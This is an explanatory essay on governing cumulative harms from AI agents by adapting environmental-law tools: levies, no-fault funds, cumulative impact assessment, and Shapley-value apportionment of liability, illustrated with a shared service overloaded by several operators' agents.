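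Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, suggested a levy for information harms in *Data Pollution* (2019). He argued that privacy law treats the misuse of personal data as an injury to the person the data describes, although much of the damage falls on other people and on public institutions. For example, if a campaign uses data about some voters to distort an election, the result affects citizens who never gave anyone their data. Ben-Shahar thought that lawsuits, contracts and disclosure rules would do little about this damage, just as they had done little about factory smoke. He proposed adapting the tools of environmental law by limiting how much data companies collect, taxing that data and making companies liable for leaks.

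The tax rate is hard to choose because the same amount of data can do different amounts of harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever the fuel was for, but a hospital's research records and a fraudster's list of targets could be the same size. A levy on AI-written text would have this problem too, because a fake review may be as long as an honest one. Different rates for different uses would help, but someone would have to check what each user was doing, which the tax was supposed to make unnecessary.

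Server load is easier to price, but a flat rate works poorly for a threshold harm because the same request does more damage at busy times. A website's owner could charge ten times as much per request once load passes 80 percent of capacity, and would need only a contract to do so. Agents whose work can wait would then have a reason to postpone it. They might all postpone it to the same cheap hour, as the shopping agents described earlier all switched to the same energy retailer. The owner would therefore have to keep adjusting the price.

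### Paying victims from a no-fault fund

A levy can discourage harm without compensating anyone. To compensate victims as well, a legislature can put the money into a fund that pays them without anyone having to decide whether a company was at fault.

Congress created the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the vaccine business. Manufacturers pay a tax on each dose into a trust fund. A person who believes that a covered vaccine injured them files a claim against the federal government, and a court official called a special master decides it. The claimant doesn't have to show that the vaccine was defective or that its maker was careless.

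Claimants also don't always have to prove causation. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine, with the period in which the first symptom must appear. If someone has anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, within four hours of a measles shot, for instance, the program presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. People with unlisted injuries can still claim but have to prove causation. Successful claimants receive their medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering.

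A fund for website outages could be much simpler. Suppose operators' agents send 30 billion requests a year to shared services, and each operator pays a twentieth of a cent per request. That raises $15 million, enough to cover one outage like the example. The fund could send $15 to every programmer who was logged in when the website failed. Nobody would need to hire a lawyer or find out whose requests had overloaded the database. Some people who were logged in but not working would be paid too, but excluding them would probably cost more than it saved.

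Tenants could receive an average overcharge in the same way, if an economist could estimate it for their city. A fund would do little for people misled by AI-written pages. The vaccine table works because doctors know that certain injuries tend to follow vaccination within hours or days, and nobody can make such a list for a gradual change in beliefs.

No-fault funds can be slow. The 1986 law set a 240-day deadline for decisions, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. Disputes over causation had moved from ordinary courts into the program. A fund that pays fixed sums for recorded events should avoid most of that delay.

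Companies would want protection from lawsuits in return for paying the levy. Vaccine claimants generally have to go through the compensation program before they can sue a manufacturer, whereas Vermont's climate law preserves every other remedy. An AI company would benefit from such protection if the levy were small, but it would hurt victims if the fund ran out of money.

### Rates that reward care

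A flat levy's main weakness is that it does little to encourage care. Suppose two companies each send 100 million requests a year and pay a $50,000 levy. Company A also spends $10,000 on making its agents wait longer after each failed request, while Company B's agents retry immediately. The levy is the same for both, so A is $10,000 worse off for having protected everyone else. If the fund gave a 40 percent discount for the precaution, A would save $20,000 and end up $10,000 better off than B.

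The vaccine tax began with rates that varied by risk. Congress originally charged $4.56 for a dose of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, but only 6 cents for the version without pertussis, the part that people blamed for most of the injuries. In 1997 it switched to a flat 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. The tax on the version without pertussis rose to $1.50, 25 times the old rate, although the vaccine had not become more dangerous. Even the original rates were set by type of vaccine, so a manufacturer that made a safer batch paid the same as its competitors.

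In most US states, a large enough employer pays a higher or lower premium for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work, depending on its own past claims. An AI fund could adjust each company's payments in the same way for a service that requires users to log in, but not for anonymous fake reviews, because the fund's administrators wouldn't know whose model had written them.

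The fund could instead investigate a random sample of claims. If it received 20,000 claims over fake reviews, it might trace 200 of them as thoroughly as possible and set each developer's rate based on the results. This would cost far less than tracing every claim, and developers would still have a reason to make their models refuse requests for fake reviews. The method would work poorly for small developers, which might not appear in the sample.

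Every adjustment also gives companies something to lobby for. Under New York's formula, at the rate the sponsors used for Alpha, a company just over the one-billion-ton threshold would owe about $16 million a year, while one just under it would owe nothing. An AI levy would also have thresholds, and discounts that depended on what counted as a precaution. Large developers could afford to argue over each definition for years, and they would often know more about their systems than the officials setting the rates.

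## Assessing cumulative impact before harm occurs

A levy lets a company keep adding load as long as it pays. A regulator, or the owner of a shared service, could instead work out in advance how much the resource can take and approve no more than that. Environmental officials call the study behind such a decision a cumulative impact assessment. It estimates the combined effect of past, present and foreseeable activities on one resource or community.

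Suppose a shared service can handle 1,000 requests a second and already carries 700 at its busiest. Twelve operators each ask to run agents that will add 30. The owner looks closely at an application only if it would add more than 5 percent of capacity, or 50 requests a second. Each operator would add 3 percent, so the owner approves all twelve. The load at peak reaches 700 + 12 × 30 = 1,060, and the service fails.

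The owner applied the rule correctly twelve times, but the rule measures only what each operator adds, and the failure depends on the total. A stricter threshold of 2 percent would catch all twelve, but an operator could then split its 30 requests into two applications for 15 each. Measuring each addition against the existing load would be worse. The first operator adds 30 to 700, or 4.3 percent, while the twelfth adds 30 to 1,030, or 2.9 percent, so the operator that arrives when the service is already overloaded would appear least harmful.

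In *Introducing Cumulative Environmental Impacts as a Central Problem for Law*, Nelson (2025) attributes the decline of the Bathurst caribou herd in northern Canada to several diamond mines, roads and other industrial activity across its range, and notes that projects of this size are often highly regulated.

Ordinary environmental assessments treat everyone else's effects as part of the background. *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts* (Nelson and Shirley, 2022) reports provisions on cumulative effects in the national assessment laws of 113 countries and cites courts that have treated even a small addition to an already damaged environment as significant. A court that reasoned this way would stop the eleventh and twelfth operators but would do nothing about the first ten, whose combined effects had already reached the limit.

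### The procedure

*Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights* (Christofi, 2023) describes how environmental assessors study cumulative effects. For the shared service, the steps would go roughly like this.

1. Choose what to protect and how to measure it. The owner might choose the prompt start of customers' tests, measured by requests per second in the busiest hour. A daily average would hide the problem, because a service can fail at noon and sit idle all night.
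2. Set the baseline. The load is 700 now, but the owner should also look back. If it was 500 a year ago, the service has lost two-fifths of its spare capacity since then.
3. List the past, present and foreseeable contributors. These include the existing customers, the twelve applicants and any companies likely to apply soon.
4. Estimate the combined effect, including interactions. Simple addition gives 1,060. But 60 requests then fail each second, and if the agents resend them, the service faces 1,120 a second later.
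5. Compare the result with a limit. The owner might set it at 950, to leave a margin for error. That leaves room for 250 more requests, and the operators want 360.
6. Allocate the room, attach conditions or refuse. The owner could give each operator 20 requests, approve all twelve but make four of them run only at night, or approve eight and refuse four.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Nelson (2025), in *Information*, lists four sources of impact that assessors must count: activity that complies with its permit, activity that breaches it, activity that needs no permit, and background effects. In this case, these would be customers within their limits, customers over their limits, crawlers that never signed up, and ordinary changes in the number of human visitors. An owner who counted only paying customers would set the limit too high.

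The arithmetic shows how much capacity is left but not who should get it. Serving applicants in order of arrival rewards speed, and an auction rewards wealth. Equal shares ignore that some work is more urgent. All three methods also leave the existing customers' 700 requests unchanged.

An applicant might instead pay an existing customer to cut its load by 30 requests, which environmental lawyers call an offset. Nelson (2025), in *Regulatory Intervention*, warns that offsets assume one impact can stand in for another, which isn't always true. If a customer gives up 30 requests at midnight, that doesn't free any capacity at noon. Another strategy she describes is helping the resource or its users cope. In California's Central Valley, public programs can pay to deepen household wells while farms go on pumping groundwater. The owner of the service could similarly buy more servers, but someone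 would have to pay for them.

Nelson also compares limits on a total with rules that require a particular technology. A rule that every agent wait ten seconds before resending a failed request would help, but the load would still grow with each new agent. Under a limit on the total, everyone's share shrinks as more operators arrive, but the owner has to monitor traffic continuously. Checking that an agent has the right settings takes only one inspection.

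### The Great Barrier Reef

Nelson argues that laws on cumulative problems have four functions: defining what to protect, gathering information, changing what contributors do, and coordinating the authorities involved. Her study of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, *Coral, Coal, and Cattle* (2025), describes a success and a failure.

In 2009 the World Heritage Committee, the international body that lists protected sites, learned that Australia had not told it about a large gas plant under construction inside the Great Barrier Reef's protected area. The committee urged Australia to assess the whole reef and hinted that it might list the site as "in danger", which would have hurt tourism. The national and Queensland governments finished the assessment in 2014. It mapped where pressures such as sediment, fresh water and heat overlapped.

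Much of the sediment comes from cattle land, where clearing and overgrazing erode the soil. The assessment led to new legal measures against this pollution, which Nelson thinks governments would probably not have adopted otherwise. Its effect on the coral is harder to judge, because up to fifty years can pass between a change on the land and a measurable change in pollution. Critics had also long complained that many farms ignored the existing rules.

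The assessment failed to address greenhouse gas emissions. Queensland's government, which approves the state's coal mines, decided that climate change "cannot be addressed by the Program due to its global nature". The assessment therefore considered how the reef might adapt to warming but not whether to limit the mines' emissions. When Nelson wrote, the reef was going through its fifth mass bleaching in a decade.

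Queensland governs all the land the sediment came from, but the greenhouse gases came from everywhere. If a case is easier when one authority governs all the sources of harm, then a server with a single owner is an easy case for AI, and the quality of text across the whole web is a very hard one.

### US and European assessment rules

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) was the model for most assessment laws. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as approving a pipeline. For decades, apart from a short break after 2020, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, also required agencies to consider cumulative effects.

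The council withdrew all of those regulations in February 2025, effective that April, so agencies no longer have to follow them. According to *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* (2026), this removed the binding framework that contained the duty to consider cumulative effects. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program dates the final version of the withdrawal to January 8, 2026.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. It held that the agency approving a planned railway to carry crude oil out of Utah did not have to study the extra drilling and refining the railway might lead to, because those were separate projects. An agency reviewing one of the twelve operators could probably decline to study the other eleven for the same reason. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 13 later NEPA cases and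 found that agencies had won nearly all of them.

Agencies then rewrote their own rules. The Interior Department dropped its requirement for cumulative impact analysis in February 2026, when it rescinded more than 80 percent of its NEPA regulations, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that agencies' new procedures narrow the effects they must analyze and bar them from doing new research to complete a review. An agency may still choose to look at cumulative effects, but doing so would be hard if nobody had already collected the data.

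More changes are likely. On December 1, 2026, Congress passed a bill to speed up permits and sent it to President Trump, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (Gearino and Lavelle, 2026) reports that advocates of clean energy and of fossil fuels both found things to like in it, while many environmental groups warned of disaster. One version, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), describes NEPA as a procedure that informs decisions without requiring any particular outcome. It also has a section on collecting data about "computational load entities", presumably including data centers, which could help people assess AI's effect on the grid if it survived into the final law.

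Even in its strongest form, NEPA would not have stopped the twelve operators. It covers the actions of federal agencies, and an agency that has studied the harm properly may approve the project anyway.

The EU has two main laws on environmental assessment, which Christofi describes as they stood in 2023. One covers individual projects and requires a developer to consider the "cumulation of effects with other existing and/or approved projects". Read literally, this means that if the twelve operators all applied in the same week, none would have to count the other eleven, which would not yet be approved. The other law covers government plans and programs, such as a regional energy plan. It suits the problem better because officials look at the whole region before any developer applies. Neither law sets a limit on the total impact of projects.

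### Laws that can refuse a permit

A few laws require a study and also restrict permits based on its findings. New Jersey's Environmental Justice Law of 2020 applies to polluting facilities, such as incinerators and large power plants, in communities with many low-income, minority or non-English-speaking residents. If a new facility would make a community's combined burden heavier than that of other communities, or add to one that is already heavier, the state must refuse the permit unless the facility serves a compelling public interest there. If an existing facility wants to expand, the state can only impose conditions. A similar law for the shared service would turn away some of the twelve newcomers but let the existing customers stay.

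South Africa's Constitutional Court reached a similar conclusion under an ordinary assessment law in a case about a filling station. Officials had approved the station without considering how a growing number of filling stations would affect the local groundwater or existing stations (Nelson, *Law and Cumulative Environmental Problems*, 2025). The court set the approval aside, but officials could have approved the station again after a proper study.

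The US Clean Water Act comes closest to the procedure above because it uses a number. When a river is too polluted to meet its quality standard, regulators calculate a "total maximum daily load", the most of a pollutant that the river can receive in a day and still meet the standard. They then divide it:

*L* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) + *b* + *m*

Here *L* is the total load, each *a* is the allowance of one factory or sewage plant, *b* covers natural background and scattered sources such as farm runoff, and *m* is a margin of safety. The permit for each factory or plant has to fit its allowance.

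The weak point is *b*. Federal permits generally do not cover farm runoff, so a river can stay polluted even if every factory complies with its permit. Similarly, a permit system for large AI companies would not cover models that people run on their own computers.

### From environmental law to AI

Smuha (2021) argues in *Beyond the individual* that EU lawmakers should treat some harms from AI as they treat pollution. Her examples are damage to equality, democracy and the rule of law. Individual lawsuits address such harms poorly because victims often don't know that an AI system affected them, have lost too little to justify suing, or agreed to the practice in return for some benefit. The damage also reaches people who never used the system.

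She takes three mechanisms from environmental law. The first is public oversight, including a published impact assessment before anyone deploys a system that could harm society. The second is a public agency that monitors AI's effects, as the European Environment Agency does for air and water. The third gives members of the public rights to see information, comment on public projects, and challenge unlawful decisions without proving that they were personally harmed.

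For harms with many contributors, the monitoring agency is probably the most valuable of these. Smuha's impact assessments would examine one system at a time, so twelve operators could each publish an honest and reassuring assessment. Only someone who sees all twelve can add up their effects. The legal rights would be the next most useful, because a resident could use the agency's figures to challenge the thirteenth approval. Smuha admits that the rule of law is much harder to measure than an oil spill, but she suggests breaking it into parts that an agency could track.

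Christofi makes a more detailed proposal for "smart cities", which use sensors and algorithms to run public services. Cities usually acquire these systems one project at a time. Christofi cites a count of 321 such projects in Amsterdam, with no central strategy behind them. A city might install cameras in busy squares, then sensors in parks to study how people exercise, then street lights that dim when a crowd gets loud. Each project could be a reasonable trade of some privacy for a public benefit, but together they might leave residents with nowhere to go unobserved.

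European data protection law requires an impact assessment for many of these projects, but it doesn't require the assessor to consider other projects or publish the result. Christofi would have cities keep a register of projects, publish past assessments, and involve residents. The municipality would lead the assessment and consult data protection authorities and other public bodies. Amsterdam already makes anyone who collects data with sensors in public spaces report the sensors. Researchers in Belgium have tried guided walks, on which they point out the technology in a street and ask residents what they think of it.

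This would be a good way to carry out the first three steps of the procedure. The fifth step is harder, because no one knows how many cameras a city can have before its residents lose their privacy. A city council could still set a limit, such as four cameras per square, as long as it admitted that the choice was political. A municipality that runs many of the projects itself would also need an independent check on its work.

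### Whether the EU AI Act covers combined effects

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Systemic risks include foreseeable harm to society as a whole that can spread widely, so a provider should consider the combined effects, across operators, of millions of people using its model.

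The EU AI Act's duty to assess systemic risk probably doesn't cover the combined effect of different providers' models. The relevant article refers to risks from "models" in the plural, so a determined regulator might argue that each provider has to consider its rivals' models too. But the duty falls on each provider separately, and the Act doesn't entitle a provider to see its competitors' usage figures. If ten providers each reported that their model added 3 percent to some problem, the Act would make nobody responsible for combining the reports. The European Commission's AI Office could do so, since it can request information from all of them.

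Many diffuse harms would fall outside Article 55 anyway. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but simple requests from cheap models can take down a website. Companies that only operate agents have no duties under the article.

### Who could run an assessment

The best assessor depends on who can see the contributors and who can say no to them.

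| Harm | Possible assessor | Data needed | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded website | The website's owner | Each customer's requests, minute by minute | Tested capacity minus a margin |
| Higher electricity prices | Grid operator and state regulators | Load that data centers request and actually use | Supply expected in each year |
| Prices raised by agents | Competition authority | Sellers' prices, and which sellers use agents | A set rise in margins over a similar market without agents |
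| False or fake text | Large platforms, with a public agency checking | Random samples of posts, and developers' usage figures | A rate of fakes on one site, but none for the web |

The website's owner could start immediately, since it has the logs and can refuse a customer by contract. But it has a reason to set the limit too high, because it earns money from each customer and may not bear the whole cost of an outage. Customers could ask an outside auditor to test the capacity figure.

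For electricity, the contributors and the limit can both be measured, but the authority to decide is divided. PJM forecasts demand for its whole region, while local utilities connect the data centers under their own states' rules. If one state rejected a data center, it might be built in a neighboring state and raise the same auction price.

Price-setting agents show why the list of contributors must include foreseeable ones. In the German study of petrol stations, margins rose only once every competing station nearby had adopted pricing software. An authority assessing the first station would therefore find no effect and approve its software, unless it also considered what would happen if the other stations did the same. Competition authorities generally have no power to approve software before a company uses it, so a legislature would first have to give them that power, or at least require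 sellers to register their pricing agents as Amsterdam registers sensors.

For harms involving information, even the first step, specifying the bad outcome, would be difficult. Li and colleagues argue that anyone assessing gradual harm from AI must do this in advance, because repeated use can also teach and support people. The amount of AI text on the web is therefore a poor target for limits. The share of fake reviews on a travel site is a better one, since most people agree that fakes are bad and the site can check a sample. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess how their services affect fundamental rights, as Christofi notes, and these platforms see posts from every developer's models. They don't see private conversations with chatbots, so they would still miss slow changes in what people believe.

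### How assessments go wrong

An assessor can lose track of what counts as normal. Suppose the load reaches 1,060 and tests start a few seconds late. Customers get used to it, and the owner decides a short delay is acceptable and raises the limit to 1,060. A year later, the owner raises it to 1,120 for the same reason. Nelson calls this a shifting baseline and thinks the danger is greatest when officials can redefine what is acceptable project by project. A baseline that follows a trend has the same fault. If the owner expects 10 percent annual growth and measures only departures from that, a rise from 700 to 770 counts as no change. The owner should record the original figure and change the limit only in a separate, public decision.

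Missing data is a harder problem to solve. Operators won't want competitors to see their planned traffic, because it reveals something about their plans for new products. They may also exaggerate it to reserve a larger allowance, much as developers asked AEP Ohio for far more power than they turned out to want. Even the Great Barrier Reef's monitoring program, which combines data from many organizations, apparently isn't linked to individual mines' and farms' reports of their own impacts. AI companies could give their figures in confidence to the assessor, who would publish only the total. Requiring a deposit that a company loses if it doesn't use its allowance would discourage exaggeration.

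Good data is of little use if nobody has authority over the total. London was able to introduce steep charges for all but the cleanest vehicles in 2019 because one city government controlled the zone, and Nelson reports that air quality has improved dramatically. No one has such authority over the web. A country could limit the AI text that its companies publish, but most of what its citizens read might come from elsewhere.

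Assessments are also slow and expensive, and Christofi concedes that some assessors want a quick, cheap process. The plan for the reef is revised every five years. Given the growth that GitHub was planning for, a limit on AI traffic reviewed on that schedule would be useless within months. The owner of a service should recalculate the remaining room automatically, perhaps every day, and save the full procedure for deciding what to protect and how to share it.

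### A measure of excess for the courts

An allocated limit can still help after it has failed to prevent a harm. Suppose the owner of the shared service allows each of the twelve operators 20 requests a second and holds the existing customers to their combined 700. The allowances total 700 + 12 × 20 = 940, which the service can handle.

Now suppose three of the operators each send 60 requests instead of 20. The load reaches 1,060 and the service fails. Removing one operator's extra 40 would still leave 1,020, so none of the three alone is a but-for cause of the failure. Removing all three excesses, however, would have kept the load to at most 940, so the three are a but-for cause as a group. A judge can leave out the nine operators that kept to their allowances.

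Each operator's excess is what it sent minus its allowance, or zero if it sent less. A court can use that figure as evidence of fault and possibly as a basis for dividing the damages. If a statute or regulation set the allowances, many US courts would treat exceeding one without a good excuse as careless in itself. In the outage with four hundred companies, every company had also kept within a usage limit, but nobody had checked that the limits added up to less than the website could handle. A judge can therefore learn little from a contract's limit about who caused an overload unless someone first worked out the total.

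The method depends on the owner setting the limit correctly. If the service fails at 930 while every operator is within its allowance, the operators have a good defense, but the owner doesn't because it overestimated the capacity. The operator of an anonymous crawler with no allowance also lacks a good defense, since everything the crawler sends is excess, but it can be held responsible only if someone can find out who it is.

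## Comparing the rules on one worked case

Suppose five operators run AI agents on a shared service that fails once its load reaches 60 units. One afternoon, operator A's agents put 40 units of load on it, B's 25, C's 15, D's 10 and E's 10. The load reaches 100, the service fails, and its users lose $100 million. C is insolvent. The service logged E's 10 units, but nobody can identify E.

The table shows what each operator would owe under each of six rules, in millions of dollars. It leaves aside the problem of fault and assumes that a court can hold liable every operator that counts as a cause. Parentheses mark sums that the victims cannot collect because the debtor is C or E.

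| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Several liability by share of load | 40 | 25 | (15) | 10 | (10) | 75 |
| Joint liability, orphan shares spread | 53.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 13.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Levy on operators above 20 units | 61.5 | 38.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Excess over an allowance of 11 units | 61.7 | 29.8 | (8.5) | 0 | 0 | 91.5 |
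| Shapley value | 45 | 20 | (11.7) | 11.7 | (11.7) | 76.7 |

**But-for test.** Without A, the load would still have been 60, and the service would still have failed. Removing any other operator would have made even less difference, so nobody is liable. A judge could avoid this result by treating the five as a group, since together they certainly caused the outage. Geistfeld argues in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* that courts already reason this way in the DES cases. The claimant proves causation against the whole group, and each defendant then pays only for its own part in the harm. The other rules in the table are ways of measuring that part.

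**Several liability.** Each operator pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the load, as drug makers in California pay according to their share of the market. The victims bear the $25 million that C and E owe.

The **joint liability** line shows what the operators pay after a judge has divided the orphan shares among the solvent ones, as judges can in Superfund cases. A, B and D together sent 75 units, so A pays 40/75 of the loss. Before the judge divided the shares, the victims could have collected the whole $100 million from D, which would then have had to recover $86.7 million from A and B.

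**Levy.** This rule uses New York's formula for fossil fuel companies. Only A and B exceed the threshold of 20 units, so they divide the whole loss in the ratio 40 to 25. Vermont's formula would charge A $40 million and B $25 million, leaving $35 million unpaid. If B had sent 20 units, it would have owed nothing, and A would have owed the whole loss under New York's formula.

**Excess.** Suppose the service's owner had assessed how much the service could take and allowed each operator 11 units, or 55 in all. A exceeded its allowance by 29 units, B by 14 and C by 4, for a total of 47. A therefore owes 29/47 of the loss. D and E stayed within their allowances and owe nothing, so the victims lose nothing if E can't be found.

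The result depends heavily on how the owner set the allowances. If each allowance had been 55 percent of the load its operator later sent, the allowances would still total 55 units, but the excesses would be proportional to the loads, so the bills would match those under several liability.

### How the Shapley value works

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his method in 1953 for dividing any result that several participants produce together. The five operators could join the service one at a time in 120 different orders. In each order, one operator raises the load from below 60 to 60 or more, and the method charges that operator the whole loss. Each operator owes the average of its charges across all the orders. A is decisive in 54 of them, so it owes 45 percent of the loss.

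The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. Operator *i* owes

φᵢ = the sum, over every group *S* that excludes *i*, of [*s*!(*n* − 1 − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of operators, *s* is the number in the group *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the loss the group would have caused by itself. The exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 4! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. In this case, *v*(*S*) is $100 million if the group's loads add up to at least 60, and zero otherwise.

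The first bracketed part of the formula is the chance that exactly the members of *S* have joined before *i*. With five operators, this chance is 1/20 for each group of one, 1/30 for each group of two and 1/20 for each group of three. The empty group and groups of four don't matter here, because no operator can cause the failure alone and any four can cause it without the fifth.

A makes the difference whenever the operators before it have added at least 20 units but fewer than 60. This holds for one group of one (B alone), all six groups of two, and all four groups of three. A's share is therefore 1/20 + 6/30 + 4/20, or 45 percent. The next table gives the same count for each operator.

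| Operator | Groups of one it tips over | Groups of two | Groups of three | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 4 | 45% |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 20% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11.7% |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11.7% |
| E | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11.7% |

C and D owe the same, even though C sent 50% more. A group can bring the service down if it contains A and B, A and any two of C, D and E, or B and all three of C, D and E. C, D and E are interchangeable in these groups because C's extra five units never decide whether a group reaches 60.

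If the service failed at 55 units, A and C would be enough to cause the failure by themselves, but A and D would not. C's share would rise to 16.7 percent, the same as B's, and D's would fall to 8.3 percent. An owner who knows the service's capacity only to within 10 percent therefore can't tell whether C should pay the same as D or twice as much.

### The case for the Shapley value and its sensitivity

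Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, recommend this method for harms on which the but-for test fails. In one of their examples, three firms carelessly pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a pond, where more than 75 units kill the salmon. Under the but-for test, the largest polluter pays for all the damage, although it could not have killed the fish alone. The Shapley value assigns it two-thirds of the damages and each of the others a sixth.

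They argue that the but-for test covers only what happens when someone leaves the full group. The sufficient-set test does cover smaller groups, but a judge can learn from it only that A and D are both causes, not whether A was the greater cause.

They also rely on a proof that the Shapley value is the only method with four properties:

- the shares add up to the whole loss
- someone who never makes a difference pays nothing
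- two people who always make the same difference pay the same
- dividing two separate harms and adding the results gives the same bill as dividing them together

A court would probably accept the first three without argument. The last is useful when one outage leads to separate lawsuits, because the total an operator owes does not depend on whether judges hear the cases together.

The four properties don't determine who counts as a participant, and deciding that can change what each company owes more than the choice of rule does. Suppose A had divided its business into two companies that each sent 20 units. Each would owe 20 percent, so A's owners would pay 40 percent instead of 45. B's share would rise from 20 percent to 28.3 percent, although the traffic was the same. Under several liability, splitting a company doesn't change what anyone owes. The three hundred companies that use one developer's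 model raise the same problem, since a judge could count them separately or as one participant.

The service's owner could also count as a participant, because the owner chose a capacity of 60 units and the service would have survived with a capacity above 100. With the owner included as a sixth participant, the owner bears 45 percent of the loss, A bears 25, B bears 10, and the others bear 6.7 each. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the more general example of a forest fire, where oxygen counts as a cause only if the person describing the fire treats it as something that could have been different. Many disputes about causes are disputes about such choices. A judge would have to decide whether 60 units was a reasonable capacity before calculating anyone's share.

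### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004) grade causes another way in the computer science paper *Responsibility and Blame*. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the cause became decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before a supporter's vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

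In the five-operator case, *k* is 1 for every operator, so everyone's degree is 1/2. If D had not run, the load would have been 90, and A's 40 units would have been decisive. If A had not run, the load would have been exactly 60, and each of the other four would have been decisive.

These degrees add up to 2.5, so they cannot be used directly as shares of the cost. Scaling them down to total 100 percent would charge every operator $20 million, even though D sent less traffic than A. Each operator's degree also falls as the harm becomes more overdetermined. In an election won by 1,001 votes to 0, each voter's degree is 1/501. Similarly, each operator would have a smaller degree of responsibility for a massive overload than for a slight one.

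Chockler and Halpern's related measure, the degree of blame, is more useful to a court. It is a person's average degree of responsibility over all the situations they thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

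Suppose D thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the other four would be as busy as they were, and that otherwise the service would be almost idle. D's degree of blame is 1/10 × 1/2, or 5 percent. If the owner had warned D that morning and the chance was really 9 in 10, D's degree of blame would be 45 percent. A judge can also use what D should have known, which is similar to how courts already assess carelessness.

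Blame of this kind could adjust a division based on causation. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) connects a weighted version of the Shapley value with the Restatement Third's two steps, which divide damages first by causation and then by responsibility. If a harm required both of two operators and one was twice as blameworthy as the other, the more blameworthy operator would pay two-thirds instead of half. The weights have to be chosen carefully when either operator alone would have been enough to cause the harm, because the usual formula would then charge the more blameworthy one less.

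### Dividing responsibility among thousands of agents

Five operators can join in 120 orders, but twenty can join in more than two quintillion, so an analyst would have to check a random sample instead of every order. A sample of 10,000 would usually give D's share to within about 0.6 percentage points. With four hundred operators of roughly equal size, each owes about 0.25 percent, and an estimate from a sample of the same size could be off by 0.1 points, or 40 percent of what the operator owes. A larger sample would fix that, and faster exact methods exist when the harm depends only on whether a sum of known loads passes a known limit.

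In the five-operator case, the analyst works out what each group would have done on its own by adding up loads. This is much harder in real systems because agents react to one another. If A's agents had been absent, B's might have finished sooner or sent more, so the analyst would have to rerun the system with different groups of agents.

Researchers have started applying Shapley-style shares to agents built on language models, mostly within a single team. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses them to train the members of a team. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the Shapley value to the steps of a failed run. If a failure happens only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one prevents it, so each looks fully responsible and their effects add up to about 200 percent. Testing each step with the other already corrected makes both look harmless. The Shapley value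 assigns half of the responsibility to each step.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such shares depend on how the agents pass work to each other and how consistently an evaluator scores the results. In a lawsuit, each side would choose its own evaluator. A court also could not order four hundred companies to rerun their agents as they were on the day of the outage, because many of the models would have changed.

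Some harms have enough structure that responsibility can be calculated without reruns. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) studies losses that pass through a network and gives a quick way to calculate Shapley-like weights, even for large cases. The method gives more weight to participants on many of the paths along which someone could have stopped the loss, especially short ones. It suits chains of agents better than agents acting in parallel.

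*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the largest calculation so far, with 1.67 million agents. Earlier Shapley methods had handled about 1,000. It uses the Aumann–Shapley value, a variant that raises all participants' activity from zero together and assigns each one its part of the resulting increase. The outcome has to change smoothly, so an analyst would have to replace a sudden failure at 60 units with a steep slope.

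For the overloaded service, this variant gives the familiar division by volume. When the harm depends only on the total load, each operator's part of the increase is proportional to its own load, so the shares are 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10. A judge who divides responsibility this way is therefore using a well-founded variant of the Shapley value, and the other companies' shares don't change when one company splits in two.

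The researchers tested their method on two weeks of posts by 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky. For one technology topic, the 10 percent of users with the most followers accounted for 24 percent of the attention it received. When the researchers analyzed only 100 users, drawn from the most visible 5 percent, that group's share doubled to 48 percent. They proved that rescaling cannot generally correct such an error unless the outcome is a simple sum of individual contributions. A claimant who sues only the best-known companies and calculates shares from their data alone could make a similar mistake. The researchers also say that a large share does not mean the outcome would have been different without that user, so a court would still need a legal reason to treat it as a measure of causation.

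### When one operator takes more care

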